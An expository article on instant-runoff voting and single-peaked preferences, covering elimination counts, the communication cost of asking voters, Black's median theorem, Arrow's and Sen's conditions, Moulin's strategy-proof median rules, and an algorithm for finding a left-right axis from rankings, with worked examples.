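# Single-peaked preferences and left-or-right questions in instant-runoff voting

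## Single-peaked rankings, elimination voting and the cost of asking

Instant-runoff voting (IRV) elects a single winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates from best to worst. The count removes the candidate with the fewest votes, transfers each of those votes to the voter's next remaining choice, and repeats until one candidate is left or holds a majority. Some elections in Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States use it. Americans mostly call it ranked-choice voting, Australians preferential voting, and the British the alternative vote. Many research papers call it the single transferable vote (STV), including *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005), which began the study of how much information different voting rules require from voters. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu,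 Durand and Lang, 2026) follows the standard usage and keeps STV for the related rule that elects several winners, so readers of the older papers have to check which rule is meant.

By definition, IRV takes a complete ranking from every voter, but the count uses only part of each ranking, often just the first entry. Which part it uses depends on how everyone else voted. Ranking twenty candidates takes effort, which raises the question of how little voters could tell the organiser without changing the winner. They can tell the organiser much less when the candidates stand in a known order, such as left to right, and every voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones on each side of their favourite. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked.

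### The elimination, round by round

There are n voters and m candidates, and a profile is the list of all voters' rankings. At the start every candidate is active. In each round every voter gives one point to the active candidate they like best, and the candidate with the fewest points drops out. The count can stop as soon as a candidate has more than n/2 points, because that candidate keeps those points in every later round and so can never come last. Ties for last place need a rule fixed in advance.

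Here are fifteen voters and four candidates.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | B | A | C | D |
| 1 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | B | D | A |
| 2 | C | D | B | A |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

In the first round A has 5 points, B has 2, C has 5 and D has 3. Nobody has the 8 points needed for a majority, so B drops out. One of B's two supporters ranks A next and the other ranks C next, so A and C now have 6 points each and D has 3. D drops out. All three of D's supporters rank C next, so C wins with 9 points.

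The table has 60 entries, but the count used only the 15 first choices and 5 of the later ones. A's five supporters could have ranked the other three candidates in any order without changing the count, and so could C's.

Two quite different rankings can have the same effect on the count even after votes transfer. De Panafieu and colleagues number five candidates 0 to 4 and suppose they are eliminated in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. The rankings 2, 4, 3, 0, 1 and 2, 0, 1, 3, 4 agree on little beyond the favourite. Both votes count for candidate 2 until 2 is eliminated, and both then transfer to candidate 0, since the first voter's next two choices, 4 and 3, are already out.

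Real counts look similar. ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, describes "full preferential voting" as a system in which voters must show a preference for every candidate. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Full Distribution of Preferences* for one seat with ten candidates records 93,663 ballots. When officials excluded the first candidate, they transferred 229 of these ballots. They therefore needed the second choice on about one ballot in 400 at that step, although every voter had to number all ten candidates.

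The obvious way to ask voters for less is to shorten the ballot, and many elections cap the number of candidates a voter may rank. However, the winner under capped ballots may differ from the winner under full rankings. In *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022) construct profiles with m candidates in which up to m − 1 different candidates can win depending only on the ballot length, with the voters' underlying preferences held fixed.

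An organiser can instead ask for preferences during the count. The progressive protocol asks every voter for a first choice, then, after each elimination, asks only the eliminated candidate's supporters for their next choice. It always finds the true IRV winner. In the example above, it would collect exactly the 20 entries that mattered. These answers are all candidates' names, but single-peakedness lets an organiser replace each later name with "left" or "right".

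### Single-peaked rankings

An axis is a left-to-right order of the candidates, the same for all voters. A voter's peak is the candidate that voter likes best. Take the axis A, B, C, D, E, and write X ≻ Y for "the voter prefers X to Y". There are three common ways to say that a ranking is single-peaked on the axis:

1. On each side of the peak, the voter prefers nearer candidates to farther ones.
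2. Among any three candidates, the voter never ranks the one in the middle of the axis last.
3. Every top segment of the ranking (the first two candidates, the first three, and so on) is an unbroken stretch of the axis.

The ranking B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ E is single-peaked. The voter ranks the candidates to the right of B in the order C, D, E, and only A is to the left. The top segments {B}, {B, C}, {B, C, D} and {A, B, C, D} have no gaps.

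The ranking B ≻ D ≻ C ≻ A ≻ E is not single-peaked. It breaks the first condition because C lies between B and D but the voter prefers D to C. It breaks the second because C is the middle of B, C and D but ranks last among them. The top segment {B, D} also skips C. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, imagine a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%, followed by 70% and then 40%. Those views would be strange, and the ranking fails in the same way.

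Elkind and colleagues prove that the three conditions are equivalent. To see that the first implies the second, suppose the first holds but some voter ranks Y last among X, Y and Z, which lie in that order from left to right. Y is not the peak, since the voter prefers two others to it. If the peak is to the left of Y, then Z is farther from the peak than Y on the same side, so the first condition requires the voter to prefer Y to Z, a contradiction. If the peak is to the right, the voter must likewise prefer Y to X. The second condition implies the third because a top segment with a hole would contain some X and Z but not some Y between them, and Y would then be last of the three. To get from the third back to the first, take any Y between the peak and some X. The top segment that ends with X contains both X and the peak. If it is unbroken, it also contains Y, so the voter ranks Y above X,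 as the first condition requires.

The first version follows the economist Duncan Black's original definition of 1948, and the second is essentially the one Kenneth Arrow used in 1951. The third is the most convenient for running a vote. Under it, the candidates a voter has named always form an unbroken stretch, so the next can only be the candidate immediately to the left or right of that stretch.

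Every ranking is single-peaked on some axis, as Conitzer (2009) notes in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries*. The assumption restricts voters' rankings only because they must all be single-peaked on the same axis.

#### Order without distance

In the earlier ranking B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ E, the voter prefers D to A, even though A is next to B on the axis and D is two places away. The ranking is still single-peaked because A and D are on opposite sides of the peak, and none of the conditions compares candidates across it. The voter ranks the candidates on each side from nearest to farthest from the peak, but can interleave the two sides in any way.

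This makes single-peakedness weaker than the version many people picture, in which candidates and voters have positions on a line and each voter ranks candidates by distance. Conitzer calls the stronger version cardinally single-peaked and the weaker one ordinally single-peaked. If A to E stood at equal intervals, no voter ranking by distance could hold B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A ≻ E, because anyone close enough to B to rank it first is closer to A than to D.

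If five candidates have fixed positions on a line and voters rank them by distance, at most 11 rankings are possible. As a voter moves from left to right, the ranking changes only when the voter passes the midpoint between two candidates, and five candidates have ten such midpoints. If only the candidates' left-to-right order is fixed, 16 single-peaked rankings are possible.

#### How many rankings fit

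Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, get the number by fixing the peak first. Once the peak is known, the order within each side is forced. The only freedom left is which of the remaining m − 1 places in the ranking go to the left-hand candidates. If the peak is the i-th candidate from the left, there are i − 1 of those, hence $\binom{m-1}{i-1}$ rankings. For five candidates:

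| Peak | Rankings that fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A | ABCDE | 1 |
| B | BACDE, BCADE, BCDAE, BCDEA | 4 |
| C | CBADE, CBDAE, CBDEA, CDBAE, CDBEA, CDEBA | 6 |
| D | DECBA, DCEBA, DCBEA, DCBAE | 4 |
| E | EDCBA | 1 |

That is 16 rankings out of 5! = 120. Summing over all peaks gives, for any m,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\binom{m-1}{i-1}=2^{m-1}.$$

A quicker derivation starts from the bottom of the ranking. The candidate in last place must be at one of the two ends of the axis. Once that candidate is removed, the next-to-last candidate must be at one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives m − 1 choices between two options each.

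With three candidates the restriction is mild. It allows 4 of the 6 possible rankings and excludes only the two that put the centrist last. With four candidates it allows 8 of 24, a figure that *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) also gives. The fifteen voters in the election above all fit the axis A, B, C, D and use six of those eight rankings. With ten candidates it allows 512 of 3,628,800, about one ranking in 7,000, so the assumption is much stronger than in a three-way race, where it is easy to believe.

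### Head-to-head majorities

IRV counts only first choices among the active candidates. An older method compares candidates in head-to-head votes, where the one preferred by more voters wins. A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century Marquis de Condorcet, is a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. In the example, C beats A by 9 to 6, B by 8 to 7 and D by 12 to 3, so C is both the Condorcet winner and the IRV winner, though the two can differ in other elections.

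Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner at all. Take three voters with these rankings:

- A ≻ B ≻ C
- B ≻ C ≻ A
- C ≻ A ≻ B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle (or Condorcet cycle), in which the majority preference is circular even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

No axis fits this profile, because whichever candidate is put in the middle, some voter ranks that candidate last. More generally, by Black's theorem, a single-peaked profile has no majority cycles. If the number of voters is odd, the Condorcet winner is the median candidate, the one in the middle when all the peaks are listed in axis order. In the example, the eighth of the fifteen peaks is C, so C is the Condorcet winner.

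### Bits, worst cases and growth rates

We can compare ways of asking voters by counting the bits in their answers. A bit is the answer to a question with two possible answers. Naming one of m candidates takes log₂ m bits, rounded up if each voter has to send a whole number of bits. With rounding, naming one of five candidates takes three bits, as does naming one of eight. A comparison query, which asks a voter which of two named candidates they prefer, takes one bit.

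There are m! possible rankings of m candidates, so specifying one takes log₂(m!) bits. If the ranking is known to be single-peaked on a known axis, only $2^{m-1}$ rankings are possible, and specifying one takes m − 1 bits.

| Candidates | Bits in any ranking | Bits in a single-peaked ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 9 |
| 20 | 61.1 | 19 |

Ordinary questions can achieve all or nearly all of these savings. Conitzer's procedure recovers a voter's whole single-peaked ranking with at most m − 2 + ⌈log m⌉ comparison queries (the brackets mean "round up"), which is 23 for twenty candidates. It finds the peak by repeatedly halving the axis, each time asking whether the voter prefers a candidate or that candidate's right-hand neighbour. It then fills each later place with one comparison between the two candidates on either side of those already ranked.

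But IRV does not need whole rankings, so the relevant quantity is the cost of finding the winner. A protocol is a scheme for asking questions in which later questions may depend on earlier answers, and which always ends with the right winner. Its cost varies with the profile. If eight of the fifteen voters had put C first, the progressive protocol would have stopped after one round of questions. The convention is to charge a protocol for its worst case, the profile on which voters send the most bits. The communication complexity of a voting rule is then the worst-case cost of the best protocol:

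$$\min_{\text{protocols}}\ \max_{\text{profiles}}\ (\text{bits sent by all voters}).$$

Any working protocol puts a ceiling on this number. A floor is harder, since it has to hold for every protocol anyone might invent.

The measure counts only the bits that voters send, not the organiser's messages to them or computing time. De Panafieu and colleagues defend this choice on the ground that a computer does the computing while people have to answer the questions, and people who get too many questions give up or answer carelessly. That seems right, but a bit is a crude measure of effort, since some comparisons take a moment and others take an evening's thought. The measure also leaves out the time voters spend waiting for the next round.

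Exact costs are often messy, so most results give only a growth rate. A cost is O(n log m) if, for large elections, it stays below some fixed multiple of n log m. It is Ω(n log m) if it stays above some fixed positive multiple, and Θ(n log m) if both hold, which means it grows at the same rate as n log m. For instance, the information in a full ranking is log m!, which is Θ(m log m). It is at most m log m because m! is a product of m factors, none larger than m. It is at least (m/2) log(m/2) because at least half of those factors are m/2 or more.

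Tomlinson and colleagues show that when voters have single-peaked preferences, varying the ballot length cannot produce the full m − 1 different winners, but Ω(√m) different winners are still possible. Limiting how many candidates voters can rank is therefore still risky, even when every voter's ranking fits the axis.

The notation ignores constant factors, so a protocol that uses n log m bits is in the same class as one that uses fifty times as many. A society choosing among six candidates for treasurer should care more about the constant than about the class. Growth rates are good for separating rules that differ in kind. Plurality, where each voter names one candidate, requires Θ(n log m) bits. The Borda rule, which awards points for every position in the ranking, requires Θ(nm log m), so no protocol for it improves on collecting every full ranking by more than a constant factor. For IRV,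 Conitzer and Sandholm could prove only a lower bound of Ω(n log m) and an upper bound of O(n(log m)²). De Panafieu and colleagues closed that gap in 2026 by showing that the upper bound is tight when voters may hold any ranking, and the lower bound is tight when their rankings are single-peaked on a known axis.

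## Black's theorem and why the assumption became standard

When three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the majority cycle means that every candidate loses to one of the others. Suppose an organiser puts two candidates to a vote and then matches the winner against the third. If the first vote is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The candidate who sits out the first vote always wins the second, so whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the winner.

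This profile fits no axis, because each of the three candidates comes last on somebody's ballot, and on an axis only the two end candidates can come last. So single-peakedness rules out this cycle, and Duncan Black proved that it rules out all the others.

### The median candidate beats everyone

Black was a Scottish economist who studied how committees decide. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, Black (1987) recalls that an early version failed to find a publisher in 1947 and that some of its chapters came out as articles instead. He did not know then that Condorcet, Borda and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) had already worked on the subject.

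Black's 1948 article is about a committee that puts every motion to a vote against every other and adopts the one that beats all the rest, if there is one. Without some restriction on preferences, there may be no such motion, a situation Black called "by no means exceptional" (quoted in Vlek 2009, *Duncan Black*). But Black expected preferences to be single-peaked in some important practical cases. Vlek's example is the legal school-leaving age, where someone who thinks 16 is right is unlikely to prefer 18 to 17. Vlek asks whether the same holds for candidates. That case is harder because people differ in more ways than one number can record.

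The theorem is that if the number of voters is odd and all their rankings are single-peaked on the same axis, the median candidate beats every other candidate head-to-head.

To prove it, we line up the voters by their peaks from left to right. We call the peak of the middle voter, number (n + 1)/2, M.

1. Take any candidate X to the left of M. The middle voter and everyone after them in the line have their peaks at M or farther right.
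2. For each of these voters, M is either the peak itself or lies between X and the peak. Either way the voter prefers M to X.
3. There are (n + 1)/2 of these voters, which is more than half, so M beats X.
4. If X is to the right of M, the same argument works with the middle voter and everyone before them.

A majority of voters prefers M, the middle voter's favorite, to any option on its left, and a different majority prefers it to any option on its right. The first majority is the middle voter and everyone to the right, and the second is the middle voter and everyone to the left.

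Suppose a committee of five has to choose an annual budget of 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 thousand pounds.

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Cleo | 30 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Dev | 40 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Eva | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50 |

The peaks in order are 20, 20, 30, 40 and 40, so the median is 30. It beats 20 by 3 to 2, with the votes of Cleo, Dev and Eva, and beats 40 by 3 to 2, with the votes of Ann, Ben and Cleo. It beats both 10 and 50 by 4 to 1. Only Cleo puts 30 first, and IRV would eliminate it and elect 40.

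The proof does not depend on how a voter ranks two candidates on opposite sides of the voter's peak. Whether Ben prefers 40 to 10 does not affect who wins, and the organiser can find the median candidate from first choices alone.

### The rest of the majority ranking

Black's theorem gives a winner, and single-peakedness also puts the other candidates in a consistent order. The majority relation records who beats whom head-to-head. It is transitive if X beats Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z. With an odd number of voters there are no ties, so transitivity can fail only if Z beats X, which makes a cycle of three.

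Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that single-peaked preferences cannot produce a majority cycle. Suppose three candidates form a cycle, and let Y be the one in the middle on the axis. Let X be the candidate who beats Y, and let Z be the third candidate, who must beat X to complete the cycle. More than half the voters prefer X to Y, and more than half prefer Z to X, so at least one voter holds both preferences and ranks the candidates Z ≻ X ≻ Y. But no single-peaked ranking puts the middle of three candidates last.

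In the budget example, the majority ranking is 30 ≻ 40 ≻ 20 ≻ 10 ≻ 50. Nobody on the committee holds this ranking, but it fits the axis, as Elkind and colleagues show it always does when the number of voters is odd. Applying Black's theorem repeatedly explains both facts. With 30 removed, Cleo's favourite becomes 40, so the peaks are 20, 20, 40, 40 and 40, and the median is 40. With 40 also removed, everyone except Dev favours 20. With 20 removed as well, only 10 and 50 remain, and Ann, Ben and Eva prefer 10. Cleo is in the majority at every stage but the last, so the committee's ranking differs from Cleo's only in the order of 10 and 50.

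This is useful if the winner withdraws. The committee already knows that 40 comes next, and the order of the remaining options stays the same.

### Even numbers of voters

When the number of voters is even, there may be two middle peaks, and the guarantee weakens. Elkind and colleagues give an example of six voters with peaks at A, A, B, D, D and E on the axis A to E. The middle peaks are B and D. No candidate beats B, D or the candidate between them, C, even though C is nobody's first choice. Any two of these three tie, with three votes each.

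Ties can also break transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with two voters, whose rankings CAB and BCA both fit the axis B, C, A. A ties with B and B ties with C, so transitivity would require A to tie with C, but both voters prefer C to A. Outright wins remain transitive, so there can be no cycle in which each candidate beats the next.

According to *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark 2011), Black dealt with an even number of voters by giving one member the power to break ties. Another solution is to add a phantom voter, a made-up ballot that fits the axis and stays the same whatever the real voters do. This makes the total odd, so the theorem applies again. Either way, the organiser has to choose the tie-breaker or the phantom ballot before the vote.

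### Arrow's way out

Kenneth Arrow arrived at single-peakedness from a more general problem. Arrow's book of 1951, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, asks which rules can turn a profile into a collective ranking if they have to meet some modest-looking conditions. In their modern form there are five:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible profile.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
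- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter prefers X to Y, so does the collective ranking.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single voter's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective order of X and Y depends only on how each voter ranks X against Y.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates no rule meets all five conditions. Assuming single-peaked preferences relaxes the first, because the rule then only has to work for profiles that fit an axis. Head-to-head majority voting meets the other four on those profiles if the number of voters is odd.

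Two of the four conditions hold for majority voting even without the axis. Weak Pareto holds because a unanimous preference is also a majority preference, and independence holds because a head-to-head vote between X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two. Non-dictatorship holds as long as the permitted profiles are varied enough for each voter to lose sometimes. Majority voting fails social ordering in general because it can produce cycles, but the transitivity proof rules them out for single-peaked preferences when the number of voters is odd. When the number is even, adding the phantom ballot gives the same result. Weak Pareto still holds because one phantom cannot outvote a unanimous electorate.

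Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2019), in *Arrow on domain conditions*, note that Arrow discussed this case under the heading of "similarity as the basis of social welfare judgments". The similarity is limited. Ann and Dev disagree about nearly every pair of budgets, but they agree that 30 lies between 20 and 40. Arrow conjectured that this sort of agreement made collective decisions possible.

Arrow included the first condition, that a rule must handle every profile, because people usually choose the rule before they know the preferences. An organiser who drops it and assumes an axis claims to know something about the voters in advance. That claim is reasonable for a budget, but it needs evidence for a slate of candidates. The absence of cycles in past votes is poor evidence, because votes can easily avoid cycles without fitting any axis. Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting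 that cycles are rare in real elections anyway.

### Sen's weaker condition

In *A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions*, Amartya Sen (1966) proved that majority decisions are consistent under a weaker condition, called value restriction, which covers single-peakedness and several other restrictions as special cases. It requires that any three candidates include one whom no voter ranks first of the three, one whom no voter ranks second, or one whom no voter ranks last. Single-peaked profiles satisfy it because no voter ranks the middle candidate last. Profiles in which everyone wants a polluting factory as far away as possible along a road also satisfy it, because no voter ranks the middle of any three sites first.

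Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen's possibility theorem on majority decisions*, reduce the proof to counting. Suppose the number of voters is odd, no voter is indifferent, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Across the first two contests, voters who rank the candidates ABC are on the winning side twice, those who rank them CBA are on the losing side twice, and voters with any of the other four rankings are on each side once, so they cancel out. Since the winning sides are larger in total than the losing sides, ABC voters must outnumber CBA voters, so there is at least one ABC voter. The same argument for the other two pairs of contests shows that there is at least one BCA voter and at least one CAB voter.

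A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A needs voters with all three of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The opposite cycle needs all three of ACB, CBA and BAC. If no voter puts A last, for example, BCA is missing from the first group and CBA from the second, so neither cycle can occur. The same holds for any candidate and any place in the ranking. A longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every set of three candidates is enough to rule out all cycles.

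No weaker condition can rule out a majority cycle if it depends only on which rankings occur and not on how many voters hold them. If ABC, BCA and CAB all occur, an electorate with enough voters holding each ranking will have a cycle.

Sen's theorem is less useful to someone who wants to ask left-or-right questions, because the majority relation can be consistent even when no left-right axis fits the rankings. Suppose two voters have the ranking D ≻ A ≻ B ≻ C and a third has D ≻ C ≻ B ≻ A. Value restriction holds, because with only two different rankings at most two of any three candidates can come last, so the majority relation is consistent. But no axis fits. C and A each come last for someone, so they must be the two ends. The first ranking then requires B to be next to C, and the second requires B to be next to A. B cannot be next to both, because D also lies between A and C.

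### Misreporting a peak

So far we have assumed that voters rank candidates honestly. A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships. If voters' preferences are single-peaked on a shared axis, however, some rules that are not dictatorships are also strategy-proof.

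Suppose the budget committee asks for each member's peak and adopts the median, 30. Dev wants 40. If Dev exaggerates by reporting 50, the peaks are 20, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the median is still 30, because it doesn't matter how far above 30 Dev's report is. Dev can move the median only by reporting something below 30. Reporting 20 gives 20, 20, 20, 30 and 40, so the budget falls to 20, which Dev likes less than 30.

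Ann, on the other side of the median, can't gain by misreporting either. Reporting 10 changes nothing, and reporting 40 raises the budget to 40, which she likes less than 30. Cleo already has her favourite budget. Under the median rule, a voter who misreports can only push the result away from their own peak. The average of the true peaks is also 30, but if the budget were set by the average, Dev could raise it to 32 by reporting 50.

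A more general argument works whenever a rule elects the Condorcet winner. Suppose A is the Condorcet winner and some voter prefers B to A. The majority that prefers A to B does not include that voter, so it stays intact whatever the voter reports, and B cannot become the Condorcet winner. Barberà and colleagues note that on a fixed axis, majority rule also resists groups of voters who misreport together.

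Under IRV, a voter can still gain by casting a false ballot. With honest ballots, the committee gets a budget of 40. If Ben swaps his first two choices, 20 has one first-choice vote while 30 and 40 have two each. The count then eliminates 20, Ann's vote transfers to 30, and 30 wins. Ben prefers 30 to 40, so he gains from the swap even though every ballot still fits the axis.

#### Moulin's fixed peaks

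In 1980 Hervé Moulin found all the rules that share the median's resistance to misreporting. Fix an axis. Call a rule anonymous if it treats all voters alike, and Pareto-optimal if it never elects a candidate when every voter prefers the same other one. Moulin's theorem is that a rule is anonymous, Pareto-optimal and strategy-proof exactly when it has the form

$$\text{median}(p_1,\dots,p_n,\ \alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}),$$

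where $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the voters' reported peaks and $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_{n-1}$ are peaks that the designer fixes in advance. The total is 2n − 1, which is always odd, so the rule also works for an even number of voters.

A committee of five needs four fixed peaks. If the members report peaks of 20, 20, 30, 40 and 40, the outcome depends on which fixed peaks are chosen.

| Fixed peaks | Rule | Budget |
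|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 50, 50 | The ordinary median | 30 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | The lowest reported peak | 20 |
| 50, 50, 50, 50 | The highest reported peak | 40 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20 | Stay at 20 unless all five want more or all five want less | 20 |

All of these rules resist misreporting because a fixed peak acts like a voter who never changes their ballot, and the argument about Dev did not depend on what the other voters did. The harder part of the theorem is showing that no other rules of this kind exist. Elkind and colleagues report a helpful interpretation due to William Thomson. Suppose every voter reports one of the two ends of the axis. If the fixed peaks are in axis order, $\alpha_i$ is the result when i voters report the right end and the rest report the left. Once the designer has chosen the results for these completely polarised electorates, strategy-proofness determines the result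 in every other case.

One can also read the fixed peaks as thresholds. The winner is the leftmost candidate X for which the voters with peaks at X or to its left are numerous enough to form a winning coalition. The number needed is n minus the number of fixed peaks at X or to its left. For the ordinary median, this is always a bare majority. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, connect Moulin's version with a later description by Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti in terms of winning coalitions.

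Moulin originally considered only rules that use nothing but voters' peaks. Later work showed that this restriction was unnecessary, because on a fixed axis any strategy-proof rule under which every candidate can win must depend only on the peaks. IRV is therefore not strategy-proof, because its winner can depend on later choices. In the budget example, the contest between 20 and 40 depends on Cleo's second choice. Weymark shows that without Pareto-optimality, the rules have n + 1 fixed peaks instead, provided the candidates who can win form an unbroken stretch of the axis. Some of these rules are useless. With all six fixed peaks at 10, the committee of five would get a budget of 10 whatever it wanted.

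The axis should be fixed before anyone votes. If the ballots only have to fit some axis, a voter can change which axis that is by casting a false ballot. Barberà and colleagues cite a result by Penn, Patty and Gailmard that voting rules can then no longer resist groups of voters who misreport their preferences.

Computer scientists took up single-peakedness because the winner under some voting rules, such as Dodgson's and Kemeny's, is very hard to compute when voters may hold any ranking. Starting with Toby Walsh's work in 2007, researchers looked for restrictions on rankings that make such problems easier, and single-peakedness was an obvious first candidate. This line of work includes the finding that an axis reduces the communication an IRV election needs. The axis does not, however, give IRV the properties that Black, Arrow and Moulin found in majority and median rules.

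### More than one dimension

All these results require the candidates to lie on a single line. Suppose a committee must choose among three plans for spending on parks and roads. Plan A spends nothing on either, plan B spends 6 on parks and nothing on roads, and plan C spends 3 on parks and 5 on roads. Each of three voters has an ideal combination of spending and prefers plans closer to it in straight-line distance.

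| Voter's ideal (parks, roads) | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.1 | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| (5, 2) | 5.4 | 2.2 | 3.6 | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| (2, 3) | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 | C ≻ A ≻ B |

This is the original cycle. Each voter has a single ideal and likes plans less the farther they are from it. That is the natural way to extend single-peakedness to two dimensions, but it doesn't prevent cycles. Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield proved in the 1970s that the problem is general. Barberà and colleagues summarise these "chaos theorems" as showing that cycles persist in several dimensions, under majority voting and other rules, and that Arrow's impossibility result also returns.

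Aldrich writes in *Duncan Black* that Black believed the median theorem could grow into a general theory of politics, but that he never completed the generalisation. Later researchers recovered parts of the one-dimensional result. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions under which no alternative can win a 64% majority against the mean voter's favourite. This guarantee is weaker than Black's, since a simple majority may still prefer something else. The three voters above do not meet the conditions, because any two of them make up 67% of the electorate and can always find a combination they both prefer to the mean.

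Strategy-proofness is easier to preserve. The committee can take the median separately on each issue, and Barberà and colleagues explain that this remains strategy-proof under a suitable definition of single-peakedness in several dimensions. But groups of voters may now gain by misreporting together, and the result need not be efficient or even among the available options. In the example, the median is 2 for parks and 2 for roads, which is not one of the three plans. A committee that can set each amount freely could adopt it, but voters in an election can't combine positions from different candidates.

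## Finding the axis and checking that votes fit it

A left-or-right question only makes sense if the organiser and the voter use the same axis. De Panafieu and colleagues number the candidates from 0 to m − 1 and take that order as given, so the organiser of a real vote has to supply it. The organiser also has to check in advance that voters' rankings fit the axis, because the answers given during the vote won't reveal whether they do. Suppose a voter's favourite is eliminated and the voter's true next choice is three places away. The voter can only answer "left" or "right", and a voter who fits the axis could have given either answer, so the vote may go to the wrong candidate without the organiser being able to tell.

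### Where the order comes from

Budgets, dates and places along a road have an undisputed order, but voters' preferences may not fit it. Someone who is free on Monday and Friday but busy on Wednesday will rank the middle day last. Some lopsided rankings do fit a numerical scale. Conitzer imagines a voter who wants as much money as possible for a project up to 500, because anything more would come out of another project the voter cares about. That voter ranks 500 first, then 499, 498 and so on down to 0, followed by 501, 502 and upward. This ranking fits the scale because only the order of the options matters.

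Putting political candidates in order is a matter of judgement. *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences* (2026) states the usual assumption that voters may disagree about how far apart the candidates are but must agree on their order. Conitzer expects voters to fit such an order in elections such as a race between a clear left-winger, a clear centrist and a clear right-winger. A fit is less plausible when a candidate is left-wing on social issues and right-wing on economic ones, or when voters care about a candidate's looks or are friends with one of them.

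Conitzer points out that voters may see a published political axis as an attempt to influence the election, and that the organisers may not know enough about the candidates to draw one up. Organisers could avoid both problems by working out the axis from the voters' rankings.

### Building an axis from full rankings

When a sample of voters has ranked all the candidates, the algorithm that Escoffier and colleagues published in 2008 either finds an axis that fits every ranking or proves that there is none. It builds the axis from the two ends inward.

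1. List every candidate whom at least one voter ranks last. A candidate with neighbours on both sides cannot be last in a single-peaked ranking, so everyone on the list must stand at an end. If the list has three names, no axis fits.
2. If it has two names, put one at each end. It doesn't matter which goes on the left, because an axis and its mirror image allow the same rankings. If it has one name, put that candidate at either end.
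3. Set these candidates aside and list whoever comes last among the rest. Three names again mean failure. Otherwise, each candidate on the list goes into the next free place on the left or on the right.
4. To choose the side, take each voter's lowest-ranked remaining candidate, X, and compare X with the innermost candidates already on the axis, L on the left and R on the right. If the voter prefers X to both, this voter's ranking allows either side. If the voter prefers R to X and X to L, then X must go next to L. Otherwise X would stand between R and the remaining candidates, all of whom the voter prefers to X.
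5. Repeat until the axis is full or two voters require different sides for the same candidate.

The search ends early if some voter prefers R to both of the candidates due to fill the next places. One of those two will end up next to R, so R must be that voter's peak. The remaining candidates must then go from left to right in that voter's order, from worst to best, and the algorithm only has to check this one axis against the other rankings.

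In *Single-Peaked Preferences*, Kraiczy and Elkind give an example for readers who do not know Estonian politics. Three illustrative voters rank the five parties that sat in the Estonian parliament in 2021 as follows.

| Voter | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pro Patria | Conservatives | Reform | Centre | Social Democrats |
| 2 | Reform | Centre | Pro Patria | Social Democrats | Conservatives |
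| 3 | Centre | Social Democrats | Reform | Pro Patria | Conservatives |

Only the Social Democrats and the Conservatives come last on any ballot, so they go at the two ends of the axis, with the Social Democrats, say, on the left. Of the other three parties, voter 1 ranks Centre lowest, and voters 2 and 3 rank Pro Patria lowest. Voter 1 prefers the Conservatives to Centre and Centre to the Social Democrats, so Centre must be next to the Social Democrats. By the same reasoning, voter 3's ranking means Pro Patria must be next to the Conservatives. Voter 2 prefers Pro Patria to both end parties, so that ranking allows Pro Patria to be next to either end. Reform goes in the middle, and the axis is Social Democrats, Centre, Reform, Pro Patria, Conservatives.

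Adding a fourth voter with the ranking Pro Patria ≻ Social Democrats ≻ Reform ≻ Centre ≻ Conservatives leaves the ends the same. But this voter prefers the Social Democrats to Centre and Centre to the Conservatives, so Centre would have to be next to the Conservatives. Voter 1's ranking requires Centre to be at the other end, so no axis fits all four voters.

Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that any set of votes that fits no axis contains one of two small conflicts. Either three voters each rank a different candidate last among the same three, or two voters clash over four candidates, as voters 1 and 4 do here over Centre, Pro Patria and the two end parties. If a sample fails the test, the organiser can therefore always find two or three ballots that cannot share an axis.

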